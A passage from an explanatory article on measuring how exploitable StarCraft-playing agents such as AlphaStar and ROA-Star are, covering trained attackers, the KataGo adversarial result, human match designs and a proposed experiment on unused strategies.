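Such fast cycling is impossible to distinguish from steady progress using the weights alone. The small number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among AlphaStar's main agents is better evidence that they cycled little. It is also unclear which agents the equilibrium included. The article's text refers to all players in the league, but the chart's axis lists only main agents. If the calculation left out exploiters, a strategy that only they used could not have received weight.

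### Training an attacker

A more demanding test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new one solely to beat it. If both sides play the same race on a fair map, equilibrium play wins half the time, and the exploitability of the frozen agent π is

$$\max_{\alpha}\, w(\alpha, \pi) - 50\% \;\geq\; w(\hat\alpha, \pi) - 50\%$$

where w is the attacker's win rate. The maximum covers every possible attacker α, so nobody can compute it for StarCraft. But any attacker α̂ that researchers manage to train gives a lower bound. If it wins 700 of 1,000 games, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent's exploitability is at least 17 points. These games have to be new ones. An attacker chosen because it did best in earlier games probably had some luck in them.

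*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses a related definition that adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's stays the same. If both players always rush, each could gain 20 points by switching to defence, so the total is 40. Martin and Sandholm note that best responses are hard to find in many games, and that a small change in one player's strategy can completely change the best response to it. The second point is a good reason to freeze the agent, since otherwise the attacker may have to keep starting again.

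A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the attacker faces the same exploration problem as the agent and may miss even a common strategy. SCC's exploiters, for example, struggled to discover the Reaper rush.

Researchers can test how well their attacks find weaknesses by deliberately giving an agent one. They could train an agent against opponents that never build flying units, confirm that a hand-built air attack beats it, and then see whether a new attacker discovers the air attack. If it doesn't, its failure to beat the real agent means very little. If it does in nine runs out of ten, failure against the real agent is stronger evidence that the agent has no such weaknesses, at least none that are equally easy to find.

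Training several attackers also helps, but only if the weaker ones get enough training. Martin and Sandholm use a set of candidate responses and judge each strategy by the one that does best against it. In some games, one candidate was always the best, so the others never improved. They solved this by giving every candidate a share of the training based on its rank. With four candidates, the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. They tested the method on much simpler games than StarCraft, but it could give a slow air attack enough training to outperform a quick rush.

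The best-known attack of this kind comes from Go. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent that beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, in more than 97 per cent of games. The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well in general. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A researcher who repairs a StarCraft agent should therefore test it against newly trained attackers as well as the old attack.

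The Go result also shows that a strategy can beat an agent without being one the agent should use. To find out whether an attacker's strategy is good in general, researchers have to test it against other opponents.

### People as attackers

Human players can try strategies that no training method has found, and they can change their plans after a single loss. How much they discover depends on how the matches are set up.

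DeepMind designed AlphaStar's anonymous online games to measure its strength, not to find its weaknesses. The researchers spread the final games over several accounts to make the agent harder to identify, and they stopped evaluating an earlier version because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games. They also calculated the agent's rating as if each result were independent of the others, which would be wrong if players were learning its habits.

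By Liu's count, the Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers in 28 of its 30 games (93.3 per cent). A player who knew this could have prepared for the attack before scouting.

The matches against professionals in December 2018 did not allow for this either, because the players faced a different agent each time. According to the gaming magazine The Escapist, they often spotted a weakness during a game but could not use it in the next one. Korzekwa reports that MaNa did win a live match in January 2019 by exploiting an obvious failure in how the agent managed its units.

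Tencent's two later evaluations gave players more opportunity to learn.

| | AlphaStar (final) | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Online players | Two Masters and two Grandmasters | Three professionals |
| Knew they faced an AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Games per player | Left to matchmaking | 5 to 13 | 20 |
| Versions of the agent | One per race | Four, from days 47 to 57 | One |

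The results for TStarBot-X look better than the design justifies. Han and colleagues asked each player for at least three games in a row. Of the agent's 35 wins, 24 were against the two Masters, who specialised in other races but had to play as Zerg. The Grandmasters played Zerg at a high level, but they played only 12 games between them. The agent also followed random human strategies in half of its games, which made its own habits harder to spot.

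One Grandmaster beat TStarBot-X once in five games and said the agent was bad at multitasking. The comment suggests a specific weakness, which a longer series against the same version could have tested.

ROA-Star's evaluation was much closer to a search for weaknesses. All three professionals played Protoss, the race they specialised in, and faced the same frozen agent in both of their ten-game sessions.

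Huang and colleagues also offered the players a financial incentive to win. Each player could choose 100 yuan per game, or 150 for a win and 50 for a loss. The second option pays more to anyone who wins over half the time. Jieshi and MacSed chose it, and each won two more games than Cyan, who took the fixed fee. This difference is too small to show whether the payment affected their play.

Even 20 games are too few to confirm a counter. A player who finds a strategy in the first session that wins 70 per cent of the time, and uses it in all ten games of the second, still has a 35 per cent chance of winning six or fewer of those ten. A player with no advantage has a 17 per cent chance of winning seven or more. It would be easy to tell the two apart with 100 games, but at ten minutes each, the games would take almost 17 hours.

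A better approach is to divide the work. People can suggest the counters and demonstrate them in a few games, and researchers can then train agents to use them and test them in a thousand more. The professionals could also share what they found. If three players each discover part of a counter, separate 20-game series may never show how well the whole counter works.

### A combined test

The same methods can explain why an agent does not use a particular strategy, such as why AlphaStar's Zerg agent does not use Mutalisks. The agent may have never found the strategy, forgotten it, or rejected it. A researcher with access to the training games and stored copies of the agent could find out which happened as follows.

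1. Define the strategy in advance, for example as building at least five Mutalisks by the eighth minute. Search the training games for it, and record how often it appeared and how often it won. Then have the stored copies from those periods play it against a fixed set of opponents to see whether any of them was competent.
2. Make the final agent play the strategy against the same opponents, by giving it a suitable z or by choosing its first buildings and units. Compare its results with those of the best earlier copy.
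3. Make several copies of the final agent and force them to practise the strategy, with rewards for following it. Then remove these rewards, keep the strategy fixed, and continue training for wins alone. Train an equal number of control copies for just as long without the strategy.
4. Test both groups against the frozen agent and against a wide range of other opponents.
5. Add the successful specialists to the original agent's training opponents, let it adapt, and test the strategy again.

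The first four steps can rule out explanations:

| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No version ever played the strategy competently | Forgotten and rejected |
| An earlier version played it competently | Never found |
| The final agent still plays it as well as the earlier version | Forgotten |
| With practice, the specialists win more than the controls | Rejected because the strategy is worse |
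| The specialists play it well but still win less than the controls | Forgotten while still useful |

The last result can also occur with a strategy the agent never found. In that case, the agent explored too little, but this did not hurt its performance.

The controls matter because any copy that trains against a frozen agent may learn to beat it. If the specialists win 65 per cent of their games and the controls win 64, the improvement comes from the extra training and not from the Mutalisks. Testing against other opponents shows whether the strategy works more widely or only exploits one agent's mistakes.

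The result can depend on how much the specialists practise. In the toy model, a researcher who stopped after 500 practice games would see the air strategy winning 47.5 per cent of its games, compared with 60 per cent for the rush, and wrongly conclude that it was worse. The researcher should therefore train the specialists until they stop improving, and check their unit control as well as their build orders.

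ROA-Star's explorative exploiters show that forced practice can teach an agent build orders it would otherwise avoid. But when Huang and colleagues tested six such build orders, they measured how accurately the agents followed them, not how often the agents won. Step 4 would measure the win rate.

Step 5 distinguishes strategies that keep working from those that win only because the agent has not yet learned to counter them. Flying units, for example, may easily beat an agent with no air defences, then fail once it learns to build some. But a strategy can be worth keeping without winning most of its games. In the three-strategy game, economy loses 90 per cent of its games to rush, yet the equilibrium uses it a quarter of the time. The researcher should therefore recompute the equilibrium with the adapted agents and check whether the strategy still has any weight in it.

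Such a test would take much less computing time than training a league. At ROA-Star's speed, an agent takes about ten hours to train for 400 million steps, the number Huang and colleagues used for their six build orders. Training five specialists and five controls on the hardware for one agent would take just over four days, about 2 per cent of the computing time that ROA-Star's four agents used in 50 days. Learning to win with a strategy may take much longer than learning its build order, but even ten times as much training would take only about a fifth of the league's computing time.
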